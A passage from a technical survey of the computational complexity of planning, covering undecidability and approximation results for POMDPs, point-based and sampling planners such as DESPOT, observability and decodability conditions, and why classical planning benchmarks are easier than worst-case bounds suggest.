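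Average reward per step does not allow the same shortcut, because the rewards from any finite number of early steps do not affect the long-run average. Approximating the best average is undecidable even for a blind agent. But Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto proved that for every POMDP and every allowed error, some policy with finite memory comes within that error of the best average. A blind agent can do this with a fixed sequence of actions followed by a cycle that it repeats forever.

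A planner can therefore list the finite-memory policies from small to large, evaluate each one, and stop when it finds one that is good enough. If none is good enough, the search never ends. If an algorithm could compute how much memory is sufficient, the planner could check every policy up to that size and then answer no. Since the problem is undecidable, no algorithm can compute such a limit for every POMDP.

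Restricting an agent to finite memory is thus different from restricting it to a given amount of memory. Any finite string of actions fits into some finite memory, so deciding whether a policy can exceed a given probability of success remains undecidable for finite-memory policies, as *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) points out. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) shows that it is also undecidable whether some finite-memory policy is certain to achieve an average reward above 1/2. If the target is the maximum average of 1, the question is decidable in time exponential in the number of states and actions.

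A memory of fixed size allows only finitely many deterministic policies. With ten memory states, two actions and two signals, there are 2¹⁰ ways to assign actions to memory states and 10²⁰ ways to update the memory, or about 10²³ policies. Finding the best one is NP-hard, as it is without memory, but Vlassis and colleagues explain that the problem is in NP because checking a policy only requires solving a system of linear equations. They also found an easy case for blind agents that have no memory but can choose actions at random. If every action is as likely to move the agent from one state to another as to move it back, and the reward in each state is proportional to the probability of starting there, repeating a single action is optimal. The planner can then find the best policy by trying each action in turn.

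### Signals that sometimes reveal the state

Undecidability also depends on how long uncertainty can build up. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game of repeated rounds. In each round the agent can wait or commit. After n waits with no sign that the round has restarted, a commitment is wrong with probability 1/2ⁿ. The agent aims to commit correctly infinitely often but wrongly only finitely many times.

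The agent can achieve this by waiting for one uninformative signal in the first round, two in the second, and so on. Its chances of error are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., which add up to one, so with probability 1 the errors eventually stop. But it has to remember an ever larger number. A policy with a fixed amount of memory can only wait for a bounded time, so its chance of error per round never falls below some positive level and the errors never stop.

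In this game the agent learns the exact state at the start of every round, but Belly and colleagues proved that the general problem for POMDPs with such occasional revelations is undecidable. It becomes decidable under a stricter condition, where every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. They adapted the tiger game to meet this condition by giving the agent a small chance, each time it listens, of learning for certain where the tiger is. For POMDPs of this kind, deciding whether a policy can achieve such long-run aims with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete.

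Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, extended this by proving that, under the same condition, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of success to within any given error in exponential time. Because the agent repeatedly becomes certain of the current state, planning over a long enough finite horizon gives a good estimate. The table compares these POMDPs with the general case, for an agent trying to reach a goal.

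| Question | Any POMDP | POMDP in which every move may reveal the new state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the agent reach the goal with probability 1? | exponential time | exponential time |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | undecidable | exponential time |
| What is its best probability, within a given error? | undecidable | exponential time |

The first question is decidable for every POMDP because the answer depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is. With n states, there are only 2ⁿ − 1 sets of possible states to track, but infinitely many beliefs.

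Belly and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that revealing signals are common in practice, for example in systems that occasionally reset in a way the agent can see. Their method still gives partial answers for a POMDP without such signals, because a planner can add a small chance of revelation to every move and solve the altered problem. If no policy succeeds with probability 1 in the altered problem, none does in the original, since the agent could ignore the extra signals. If some policy does succeed, the original problem may or may not have one that does.

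Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2024), in *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs*, studied average reward for blind agents, which receive no signals. They considered a class of environments defined by ergodic properties, which roughly mean that the influence of the starting state fades with time. In this class, approximating the best value is decidable but computing it exactly is not, as is also the case with discounting.

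### Agents with a deadline

An agent that has to finish by a known time has a finite horizon, so its planning problem is decidable, although the PSPACE result still applies. The undecidability proofs need plans of unlimited length, and the plans in Condon and Lipton's construction become extremely long. Rote estimates that if the simple computer halts after m steps, the string has to repeat its record about 5 × 4^(m²) times. At a billion repetitions per second, that would take more than two months for a run of five steps and more than 10⁴⁴ years for a run of ten. On such problems, an agent with a realistic deadline has almost no chance of success whether or not the computer halts.

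Limited precision has a similar effect. In Rote's seven-state automaton, the undecidability depends on starting probabilities that can have any number of digits. A device that stores each probability in 64 bits can represent only finitely many starting points. A finite table of answers would cover them all, although the table's existence does not provide a way to compute its entries.

A deadline makes planning decidable, but in general no algorithm can estimate how much the deadline lowers an agent's best chance of success. The best chance under the deadline is computable, so adding such an estimate to it would approximate the best chance with unlimited time, and approximating that is undecidable.

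## When hidden-state planning becomes tractable

Even approximate POMDP planning is hard in general, but the hardness proofs use unusual instances where the signals never reveal the fact that determines the reward. Researchers have therefore studied POMDPs where the agent can reach only a few substantially different beliefs, where some small policy is nearly optimal, or where every signal carries information about the state.

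### Covering the reachable beliefs

Nearby beliefs have similar values, so a planner can save work by treating them alike. The distance between two beliefs is the sum, over all states, of the differences between the probabilities they assign. In the tiger game, two beliefs that assign probabilities of 0.85 and 0.97 to the left door differ by 0.12 for each door, so their distance is 0.24. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the maximum possible value is 20, and the best achievable values at two beliefs 0.01 apart differ by at most 0.2.

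*What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (Hsu, Lee and Rong, 2007) proposed the covering number as a measure of difficulty. It is the smallest number of beliefs such that every belief the agent could reach lies within distance δ of one of them. In the tiger game the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs, one for each possible lead of "left" readings over "right" ones. At δ = 0.1, the five beliefs 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 cover them all, because every longer lead gives a belief within about 0.06 of either 0.03 or 0.97.

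Hsu and colleagues proved that a planner can approximate the best discounted value in time polynomial in the covering number. Their planner searches the tree of possible futures and reuses a stored value whenever it reaches a belief within δ of one it has already evaluated at the same depth. Discounting limits how deep the search must go. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and an allowed error of 1, the tree needs 72 levels and δ must be about 0.0013.

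Hsu and colleagues wanted to explain why planners were so fast on a benchmark called Tag, in which a robot chases a target through 29 cells. The robot always knows its own position but sees the target only when both are in the same cell. There are 29 × 29 pairs of positions, plus 29 states in which the robot has tagged the target, for a total of 870. When Tag appeared in 2003, it was among the largest POMDPs anyone had attempted. Two years later a planner found an approximate solution in less than a minute, and Hsu and colleagues then did it in less than five seconds.

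The planners that solved Tag are point-based. A point-based planner simulates actions and signals from the starting belief and samples the beliefs it reaches. It then works backwards, as value iteration does, but only at those beliefs. For each one, it stores the best plan it has found as a list of the plan's expected rewards from each state. In the tiger game, the plan "open the left door" has the list (10, −100). Weighting these rewards by the probabilities in any belief gives the plan's value at that belief, so the planner can also choose actions at beliefs it never sampled. According to Hsu and colleagues, some planners of this kind have computed reasonably good policies for POMDPs with hundreds of thousands of states.

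The covering number only partly explains this success. Because the robot knows its own position, each of its beliefs in Tag spreads over at most about 30 states, and Hsu and colleagues derived a bound of 30 × (30/δ)³⁰ on the covering number. At δ = 0.1 this is about 6 × 10⁷⁵. A similar count that ignored the known position would exceed 10³⁴⁰⁰, but even the smaller number is far too large to explain a run of a few seconds. The bound allows for every way of spreading probability over 30 cells, and a robot chasing a target probably meets very few of them.

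Covers are also small when signals are precise, because only a few states remain possible. Very noisy actions and weak signals can help too, because they spread the probability smoothly, and a few numbers can describe a smooth belief. Covers are also smaller when the order of actions does not matter. A robot that makes 20 moves in four directions has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of moves. On open ground, without any signals, its belief about its position depends only on how many moves it made in each direction, which leaves 1,771 cases.

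A planner only needs to cover the beliefs that arise under a best policy, which may be far fewer than all the reachable beliefs. But Hsu and colleagues proved that approximating the best value remains NP-hard even if this smaller set has a small cover. In their proof, a searcher looks for a target hidden at a random point of a network, and the best search is a tour that visits every point once, if the links allow one. Deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic NP-hard problem. The best searcher meets only about one belief per point, but the planner has to find the tour to know which beliefs these are. Given a suitable cover of them, it could plan in polynomial time.

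### Sampling possible futures

Point-based planners usually compute a policy in advance, whereas online planners search ahead from the current belief, take one action, observe the signal and search again. POMCP (Silver and Veness, 2010) is an online planner that needs a simulator but no table of states. It represents the belief by a set of sampled states, repeatedly draws one of them, simulates a run from it and records the result in a tree of histories. At each point in the tree, it favours actions with a high average reward so far and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

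*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) ranks POMCP among the best planners in practice for large POMDPs. In the worst case, however, POMCP can neglect a good action that looked bad early on. The time it needs to find the best action can then grow like a tower of exponentials, in which each exponent is itself an exponential.

The DESPOT planner first draws a fixed number K of scenarios. A scenario is a starting state together with a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event, so any sequence of actions has exactly one outcome in it. The planner looks for the policy with the best average reward over the K scenarios. With five actions, ten signals and ten steps of look-ahead, the full tree of histories has about 10¹⁷ end points, while 500 scenarios produce at most about 5 billion. DESPOT builds only part of this smaller tree. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the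 value of each branch, extends the most promising branches, and returns the best action it has found when time runs out.

A large policy can do well on a few hundred scenarios by luck, because it can have a separate reply for nearly every one. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty for each decision point in a policy. Ye and colleagues proved that if some near-optimal policy has s decision points, a number of scenarios proportional to s × ln(s × A × Z) is enough to find a policy of nearly the same value, where A is the number of actions and Z the number of signals. The number of states does not appear in this bound.

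The bound covers the number of samples but not the computation needed to search for a policy. In the hidden-target problem, the best policy is a short list of moves, so a modest number of scenarios is enough to recognise it, but finding it is still NP-hard. The guarantee is also weak at the numbers of scenarios people use. Ye and colleagues report that 500 scenarios can work well on some large POMDPs. But for a policy with ten decision points in the example above, the theorem guarantees nothing at K = 500, because its lower limit on the value is below zero and the rewards are non-negative.

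Ye and colleagues report that DESPOT has nevertheless succeeded on POMDPs with up to 10⁵⁶ states, about as many as 186 yes-or-no variables allow. They also used it to drive a golf cart among pedestrians in real time, accounting for the pedestrians' intentions, which it could not observe. DESPOT was a core component of the system that won the 2015 Humanitarian Robotics and Automation Technology Challenge, a robot mine-detection contest. Nobody can compute the optimal policy for a general problem with 10⁵⁶ states, so success at that size means performing well compared with other planners, not coming within a known distance of the optimum.

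### Why old evidence stops mattering

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) proves an upper bound on planning time by making an assumption only about the sensors. A POMDP has observability c if the probabilities of the next signal under any two beliefs differ by at least c times the distance between the beliefs. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has observability 0.5. Listening in the tiger game has observability 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, which would fall to 0.3 if listening were right only 65% of the time.

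Suppose two observers listen in the tiger game while the prize stays where it is. One starts with a probability of 0.5 that the prize is behind the left door, and the other starts with 0.9. Once they have heard two more "left" readings than "right", their probabilities are 0.970 and 0.997. With a lead of four, the probabilities differ by less than 0.001, so the signals have almost erased the initial difference.

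Golowich and colleagues proved that this happens in every POMDP with positive observability, whatever the actions do to the state. Two observers who disagree about the state also predict different signals, and on average the next signal is evidence for the better prediction. A measure of their disagreement therefore falls on average by the amount their predictions differed, and state changes between signals cannot increase it. The full proof is longer because it must handle rare signals that push the beliefs apart. It shows that the expected distance between the beliefs shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

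A planner can therefore ignore everything except a window of recent actions and signals. It starts from a uniform belief at the beginning of the window, updates it with what the window contains, and works backwards over all possible windows instead of all possible histories. For S states, A actions, O signals, horizon H and allowed error ε, the running time is at most

H × (O × A)^(C × log(SH/ε) / c⁴),

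where C is a fixed constant. This is quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. An algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 10³⁰ at n = 1,000, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

The constants in the proof are too large for the result to be useful directly. The proof guarantees that a measure of the disagreement shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − c⁴/2⁴⁰ per step. With c = 0.5, the window would have to be more than 10¹³ steps long. For any shorter horizon, the planner would keep the whole history and save nothing. The tiger example suggests that beliefs can converge far faster.

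The condition has to hold for every pair of beliefs, not just every pair of states. Suppose there are four states and four signals, a to d. State 1 gives a or b with equal probability, state 2 gives c or d, state 3 gives a or c, and state 4 gives b or d. Any two states are easy to tell apart over several readings if the state stays fixed. But an even mixture of states 1 and 2 gives every signal with probability 1/4, and so does an even mixture of states 3 and 4. If the state jumps at random within its pair (1 and 2, or 3 and 4) after each reading, no number of readings will reveal which pair it is in. Golowich and colleagues proved that if only pairs of states have to produce different signals, planning can still take exponential time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

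### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of its variables makes a formula true, where each clause of the formula contains at most three variables. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed ε above zero such that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(εn) steps on some instances.

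Golowich and colleagues proved that, under this hypothesis, no algorithm can plan in observable POMDPs substantially faster than quasipolynomial time. If K is the largest of the numbers of states, actions, signals and steps, the running time cannot be K raised to a power that grows more slowly than log K, even when the observability stays constant. Their algorithm matches this bound except in how its exponent depends on the observability.

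A lower bound of this kind needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Such proofs usually translate a formula with n variables into a problem of size K = 2^√n. Then K^(log₂ K) equals 2ⁿ, so a planner with a substantially smaller exponent would solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. P ≠ NP alone would not rule out such a planner, because the translation takes more than polynomial time. If OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis survives outside review, the lower bound will no longer be justified, but the quasipolynomial algorithm will still work because it does not depend on the hypothesis.

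### Guessing the state from one signal

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition. A decoder is a rule, possibly a random one, that guesses the current state from the latest signal alone. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some decoder guesses correctly with probability at least ρ in every state. Because this must hold in every state, a decoder that always gives the same answer does not qualify.

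| Sensor | Observability | Decodability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger game, right 85% of the time | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Tiger game, right 65% of the time | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| True state half the time, otherwise a random one of S states | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5/S |
| The four states in two pairs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tag | 0 | at most 1/28 |
| No signals, S states | 0 | 1/S |

The four-state sensor shows why the condition is weaker. Each signal can come from only two states, so a decoder that picks one of those two states at random is right half the time, even though the signals never reveal which pair the state is in.

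Dobson and colleagues proved that for any fixed ρ, a planner can come within ε of the best value in time

(C₁ × A × O × S × H / ε)^(C₂ × log(C₃H/ε) / ρ)

apart from a polynomial factor, where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed constants. Every POMDP is at least 1/S-decodable, because the decoder can guess at random, but with ρ = 1/S the exponent grows with the number of states and the planner takes exponential time.

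To see how the proof works, suppose each guess is independently right with probability at least 0.5. Ten guesses are all wrong with probability at most 1/1,024, so at least one is right with probability above 0.999. The agent does not know which one. If it knew that the guess four steps ago was right, it could start from that state and compute its current belief exactly from its last four actions and signals. The agent's belief is therefore a weighted mixture of at most ten such beliefs, one for each step when the latest correct guess might have occurred.

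The planner stores these weights with the recent actions, signals and guesses, so it can update the weights when a new signal arrives. It rounds the weights to a grid and works backwards over the finite number of combinations. The weights retain old evidence that a window of recent signals would lose. In the four-state example, an agent that starts out knowing that the state is 1 or 2 gives no weight to a guess of 3, however long ago it learned this. The proof does not require beliefs that start out different to converge.

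The proof needs more readings than the example suggests. Dobson and colleagues count a guess as revealing with probability only ρ/2, so that the chance is the same in every state. With ρ = 0.5, ten readings include a revealing one with probability 0.94, and it takes 25 readings to exceed 0.999. For a horizon of 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and an allowed error of one point, the window is 43 steps long. With five actions, ten signals and ten states, there are about 10¹¹⁶ such windows, so this planner is not practical either.

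Decodability is easy to check. Finding the largest possible ρ is a linear program whose variables are ρ and, for each state s and signal y, the probability that the decoder guesses s after y. For every state, the chance of a correct guess must be at least ρ, and this chance is linear in the variables because the signal probabilities are known. After every signal, the decoder's probabilities must add up to 1. With 100 states and 200 signals, the program has 20,001 variables. Computing the best observability constant, by contrast, is NP-hard.

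Dobson and colleagues also proved that observability c implies decodability of at least c²/9. Their theorem therefore covers every POMDP with constant observability, and the lower bound under the Exponential Time Hypothesis also applies to decodable POMDPs. They credit OpenAI's ChatGPT with the main proof strategy for a related condition. They recognised that the strategy would work more generally and then simplified it.

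### Which real problems qualify

None of these theorems explains why planners solve Tag quickly. The robot gets the same signal whichever other cell the target is in, so the observability is zero. A decoder that has to guess among 28 cells is right with probability at most 1/28 for at least one of them. With a decodability of 1/28, a horizon of 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and an error of one point, the window in Dobson and colleagues' proof would be 594 steps long, so the planner would have to keep the whole history. Many other practical problems may also be easy for reasons that these constants do not capture.

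Both sensor conditions also require an informative signal at every step, but many tasks make the agent choose between gathering information and acting. In the tiger game, opening a door gives no information about where the prize goes next, so the full game has no observability after that action. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a condition on several steps together would be enough. Unlike decodability, their condition also requires at least as many possible signals as states.

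Size is also a difficulty because the linear program for decodability lists every state. Nobody could write it down for a compactly described problem with 10⁵⁶ states, even if each variable had its own sensor. Someone who knows how the sensors work might still find a good decoder by hand, but the planning algorithm would have to handle all 10⁵⁶ states.

A designer can sometimes make a problem meet the conditions. Golowich and colleagues point out that the way a system changes is often fixed, but designers can improve its sensors or add more. For example, a sensor that tells two states apart correctly 60% of the time has an observability of 0.2. Nine such sensors with independent errors, combined by majority vote, are right 73% of the time and have an observability of 0.47. The exponent in the running time of Golowich and colleagues' algorithm is proportional to 1/c⁴, where c is the observability,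 so the extra sensors make it about 30 times smaller.

More sensors do not help when the hidden information is an opponent's cards, and in other cases using them has drawbacks. For example, Hsu and colleagues describe a scout robot that can measure its position accurately but risks being detected by enemies each time.

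## Why typical planning problems are easier than the worst case

Even classical planning, where the agent sees the whole state and each action has only one possible outcome, is PSPACE-complete when the problem is described compactly. Bylander (1994) proved this in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* for a simple language in which a state is a list of conditions that are true or false, an action has preconditions and makes some conditions true or false, and the goal is a set of conditions that must hold at the end. Yet planners solve most of the standard test problems in a few seconds (Lipovetzky and Geffner, *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*).

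### A computer written as a planning problem

A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so with n conditions it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, but with 30 conditions it can still have about a billion. A program can decide whether a plan exists without writing it down. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, it tries every state as the halfway point and checks each half the same way. Thirty halvings reduce a billion steps to one, so the program stores only about 30 halfway points at a time, though it may run for an extremely long time.

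For the other half of the proof, Bylander represented an arbitrary computer with limited memory as a set of actions. The conditions record the symbol in each memory cell, the cell the machine is reading and the machine's internal state. Three consecutive actions carry out one step of the machine, and the goal is that the machine accepts its input. The only actions available at any point are those that match the machine's next step, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. No action has more than two preconditions and two effects, so planning can be hard even when every action is small.

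Planning takes polynomial time if actions have no preconditions, or if each action changes a single condition and its preconditions only require conditions to be true. Bylander thought interesting domains need richer actions than these, and called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning".

### Three measures of difficulty

The worst case is the running time on the slowest instance of each size. The average case is the expected running time when instances come from a stated probability distribution. The typical case is the running time on the instances people want to solve, and nobody has a formula that describes those instances.

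Worst-case, average and typical running times can differ widely. Quicksort, a common sorting method, needs on the order of 10¹² comparisons for a million items in its worst case but usually about 20 million. Programmers use it anyway, although the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that an attacker who chooses the input can force the slow case. The average can also be far from the typical time. If 999 instances in a thousand take a second and the last takes a century, the average is more than a month.

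Results about random instances depend on how researchers generate the instances. In random 3-SAT formulas, for example, each clause has three variables and rules out one eighth of all assignments. With 100 variables and 300 clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)³⁰⁰, or about five trillion, and solvers usually find one quickly. With 600 clauses, the expected number is 0.00002, so almost no formula has a solution, and solvers tend to reach a contradiction early. The hardest formulas lie in a narrow band around 4.3 clauses per variable, where a formula may have no solution or a few that are hard to find. The abrupt change from solvable to unsolvable in this band is called a phase transition.

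As the number of actions grows, random planning problems go through a similar transition, from usually having no plan to having many. Bylander found that a naive hill-climbing method, which always moves to a state that looks closer to the goal, solves most of the solvable problems. But his experiments covered the easy instances outside the transition. *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning* (Rintanen, 2004) later tested planners on the hard instances inside it. The average difficulty of random problems can therefore be low because most of them are trivial.

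Real problems need not resemble either kind. In a random formula any variable may share a clause with any other, but in a delivery problem most packages have nothing to do with each other, so a planner can deal with them one at a time. Structure can also make real instances harder than random ones. For example, a formula that encodes breaking a good cipher is hard to solve because the cipher was designed to be hard to break.

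### Ignoring what actions undo

Many planners search forward from the start, guided by an estimate of the distance to the goal. One widely used estimate comes from the delete relaxation, a simplified version of the problem in which conditions stay true once they become true. Programs can also learn such estimates from experience.

Suppose a robot arm can hold one block at a time. Block A is on B, B is on C, C is on the table, and the goal is to have C on A. The shortest plan has six actions: lift A, put it on the table, lift B, put it on the table, lift C, and put it on A. In the relaxed problem, the arm still counts as empty after it lifts a block, and the top of A still counts as clear, so four actions are enough: lift A, lift B, lift C, and put C on A. Along the real plan, the length of the shortest relaxed plan is 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. It never rises, and a planner that looks two actions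 ahead can always find a state with a shorter relaxed plan.

Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, studied this relaxed distance in 30 domains, which are families of problems with the same kinds of action, such as all blocks problems. The 30 include every domain from the first four international planning competitions, held between 1998 and 2004. In 24 of them, the relaxation detects every dead end, meaning that if the goal has become unreachable, it is also unreachable in the relaxed problem.

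A search can also get stuck in a local minimum, a region where every way out looks worse. In 17 of the 24 domains, a fixed number of steps is always enough to escape one, however large the problem. In 12 of those 17, a fixed number of steps is also enough to get off a plateau, where all states look equally good. Given the exact relaxed distance, a planner in those 12 domains can repeatedly search exhaustively for a state with a lower distance and move there, and the total work is polynomial.

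Computing that distance is itself NP-hard, so Hoffmann's planner FF uses a fast approximation. FF did very well in 11 of the 12 domains. The exception was Dining-Philosophers, where the proven limit is 31 steps. Even two choices at each step would give about two billion sequences.

Blocks problems with an arm are outside the group of 17. Suppose B is on A, the arm is holding C, and the goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The relaxed distance is 3 (put C on B, lift B, put B down). The real plan has to begin by putting C on the table, which raises the relaxed distance to 4. Putting C on B keeps it at 3, but then the arm can only lift C again. To move a tall stack onto another block, the planner has to take the whole stack apart while the relaxed distance keeps rising, so there is no fixed limit on the number of steps needed to escape a local minimum. If the description leaves out the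 arm and moves blocks directly from place to place, Hoffmann proved that there are no local minima. How hard a problem is for a given planner can therefore depend on how the problem is described.

Hoffmann looked for an NP-hard domain among those with fixed limits on both local minima and plateaus. He found none but guesses that one exists. If he is right, at least one of these domains is hard in the worst case, even though all the known examples are easy for planners.

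### Keeping only what is new

Lipovetzky and Geffner found that a planner can often work without estimating the distance to the goal. Their search explores states in order of distance from the start and keeps a state only if it makes some condition true for the first time. With n conditions, it keeps at most about n states. If it fails, it starts again and keeps states that contain a new pair of conditions, then a new triple, and so on.

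In the three-block problem, the first round keeps the states in which the arm lifts A, puts it on the table and lifts B. The arm can then put B on the table or on A, and the search keeps both resulting states because each contains something new. From either state the arm can lift C, but only the first state in which it holds C counts as new. If that state has B on the table, the next action puts C on A and the search succeeds. If it has B on A, the search fails because it discards the other state, in which A is clear. The second round always succeeds, because "the arm holds C and A is clear" is a new pair of facts.

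The width of a problem measures how much the search has to keep track of. It is the smallest k for which a chain of subgoals, each with at most k conditions, leads from the start to the goal, and one extra action turns *every* shortest plan for one subgoal into a shortest plan for the next. *Computing Planning Width*, by Song, Umboh and colleagues, illustrates this with the three-block problem. "The arm holds C and A is clear" can be a link in its chain, but "the arm holds C" cannot, because one shortest plan for it leaves B on A.

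Blocks problems with a single goal condition have a width of at most 2, however many blocks there are. Twenty blocks can form more than 10²⁰ arrangements, but 441 conditions are enough to describe them, so a search that keeps a state only if it contains a new pair of conditions stores fewer than 100,000 states.

Lipovetzky and Geffner split the problems of 37 competition domains into 37,921 problems with one goal condition each. Averaged over the domains, the first round solved 37% of them and the second another 51%. Under the same time and memory limits, the whole procedure solved 91% of all the problems, and plain breadth-first search solved 23%. More than half of the problems came from a single domain, Visitall, where the first round solved every problem. Without Visitall, the procedure solved about 80%.

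Real tasks have several goal conditions, which often makes the width large. Lipovetzky and Geffner therefore had the search reach one goal at a time while keeping those it had already reached. This solved 819 of 1,150 complete problems, while a standard search guided by a relaxation estimate solved 789. A planner that combined the novelty test with such estimates solved 1,070, slightly more than the 1,065 solved by LAMA, one of the leading planners of the time.

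Width does not provide a quick way to tell in advance whether a problem is easy. Song and colleagues proved in 2026 that deciding whether a problem's width is at most a given number is PSPACE-complete. An unsolvable problem has infinite width, so deciding whether the width is at most the number of conditions is the same as deciding whether a plan exists. The planner does not need to know the width, because it tries 1, 2, 3 and so on. Bonet and Geffner wrote in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* that there was no good explanation for why so many domains have a small width for single goals. They related small width to the existence of one general policy that solves every problem in the domain optimally.

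### Plans as formulas

Planners can also use a satisfiability solver. The planner fixes a number of steps and writes a formula that has a solution exactly when a plan of that length exists. If the formula has no solution, the planner allows one more step and tries again. For the three-block problem with six steps, the formula needs a variable for each of 16 conditions at each of seven moments and for each of 18 actions at each of six steps, or 220 in all. Kautz and Selman (1996), in *Pushing the Envelope*, used this approach to solve hard planning problems many times faster than the best planning systems of the time.

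According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, formulas from planning can have millions of variables and clauses, and people routinely use satisfiability solvers in computer security, theorem proving and program checking. Solvers can handle formulas this large because most of the variables may follow from a few. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once set correctly, lets a fast, simple procedure settle the rest. In the three-block formula, the 108 action variables form a backdoor because the starting state and the chosen actions determine every condition. If a formula with 10,000 variables has a backdoor of 12, a solver that knows the backdoor needs to try at most 4,096 settings of those 12 variables.

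However, the solver has to find the backdoor. There are about 2 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 12 variables out of 10,000, so a small backdoor helps only if the solver's rules for picking the next variable select the backdoor variables early.

### Any plan and the best plan

Finding some plan can be easy even when finding a shortest one is hard. In any blocks-world problem, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. Finding a shortest plan in this domain is NP-hard, a result that Bylander credits to Gupta and Nau and to Chenoweth.

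Finding the shortest plan is hard because blocks can be in each other's way. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can go straight to its place, because each is on the other's destination. Breaking this deadlock by putting one of them on the table first takes three moves in total, while putting both there takes four. In a large problem many deadlocks overlap, and the shortest plan depends on choosing blocks to put on the table that resolve several at once.

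The simple plan still has at most twice as many moves as the shortest one. A block can stay where it is if it and everything beneath it are already in their final places. Every other block has to move at least once, and the simple plan moves it at most twice. Bylander also cites a proof by Ratner and Warmuth that finding the shortest solution to the n × n sliding-tile puzzle is NP-hard.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Any order of visits is a valid trip, so the only difficulty is finding the shortest one. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that solvers have found provably shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a trip by 2007 that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

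A solver can establish such a gap without knowing the shortest tour. Every tour uses two links at each city, so its length is at least half the sum of the two shortest links at every city. Solvers compare their best tour with much tighter lower limits. Closing the last fraction of a percent of the gap can take an enormous amount of computation.

### Tests that planners can pass

All of this evidence comes from problems that people chose, perhaps because planners could solve them. Rintanen objected in 2004 that simple polynomial-time programs, each written for one domain, can solve almost all of the standard benchmarks. He argued that we can learn little about planners in general from such a narrow class of problems. The benchmarks' designers had made them harder mainly by adding packages or aeroplanes, until they had at least 2,000 variables and 40,000 actions.

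Some of Hoffmann's results support him. In the 12 easiest domains, a planner can always reach one more goal within a fixed number of steps, even if it only counts the goals it has not yet reached. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, the limit is 12 steps. Hoffmann regards the match as a coincidence and the limits as too large to be useful, since FF needs to look only two steps ahead in Logistics. He also reports that FF did well in three other domains, Airport, Assembly and Rovers, on competition problems that hardly involved the worst cases.

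Solving an easy domain is still an achievement for a general planner, because it isn't told the special method and has to find plans from the list of actions alone. Other tests are needed to show whether it would do as well on problems from elsewhere. *Parametrized families of hard planning problems from phase transitions* describes hard problems generated from the transition regions of NP-complete problems that resemble navigation and scheduling. The leading planners differed significantly on these problems.

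Industrial problems are less open to the objection that test problems are chosen for being easy, because companies do not choose which programs to check on that basis. But engineers may rewrite or abandon a formula that takes too long to solve, and such formulas seldom become test problems. The competition problems also include some that planners fail to solve. In the Floortile domain, Lipovetzky and Geffner's best planner solved 7 of 20 problems, and LAMA solved 5.

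## Learned heuristics and search

The relaxed distance that guides planners such as FF comes from the problem's description. A program can also learn an estimate from experience, by training a function, usually a neural network, to predict how much reward an agent can still collect from a given state. With perfect predictions, the agent would only need to look one step ahead and take the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted predicted value. Real predictions contain errors, and deeper search reduces their effect on the choice of action.

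### Looking d steps ahead

Suppose the estimate differs from the best achievable value by at most e in every state. At each step the agent searches d steps ahead, uses the estimate where the search stops, works backwards and takes the best first action. If its model of the environment is exact, its total loss against the best policy is at most

2 × γᵈ × e / (1 − γ).

Each step of working backwards multiplies the error by γ, and taking averages and maximums cannot increase it, so the computed value of each first action is off by at most γᵈe. If the search overrates one action and underrates the best one by that amount, the agent can choose an action that is 2γᵈe worse than the best. It can make such a mistake at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2γᵈe(1 + γ + γ² + ...) = 2γᵈe/(1 − γ). *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*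 (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) proves this last step, from the loss per decision to the total loss.

The table uses a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy is worth more than 20 points. It shows how far ahead the agent has to look to guarantee a loss of at most one point. The last column counts the action sequences when there are two actions and outcomes are deterministic.

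| Largest error of the estimate | Steps of look-ahead | Action sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (zero in every state) | 131 | 3 × 10³⁹ |
| 2 | 86 | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.2 | 41 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 0.02 | 1 | 2 |

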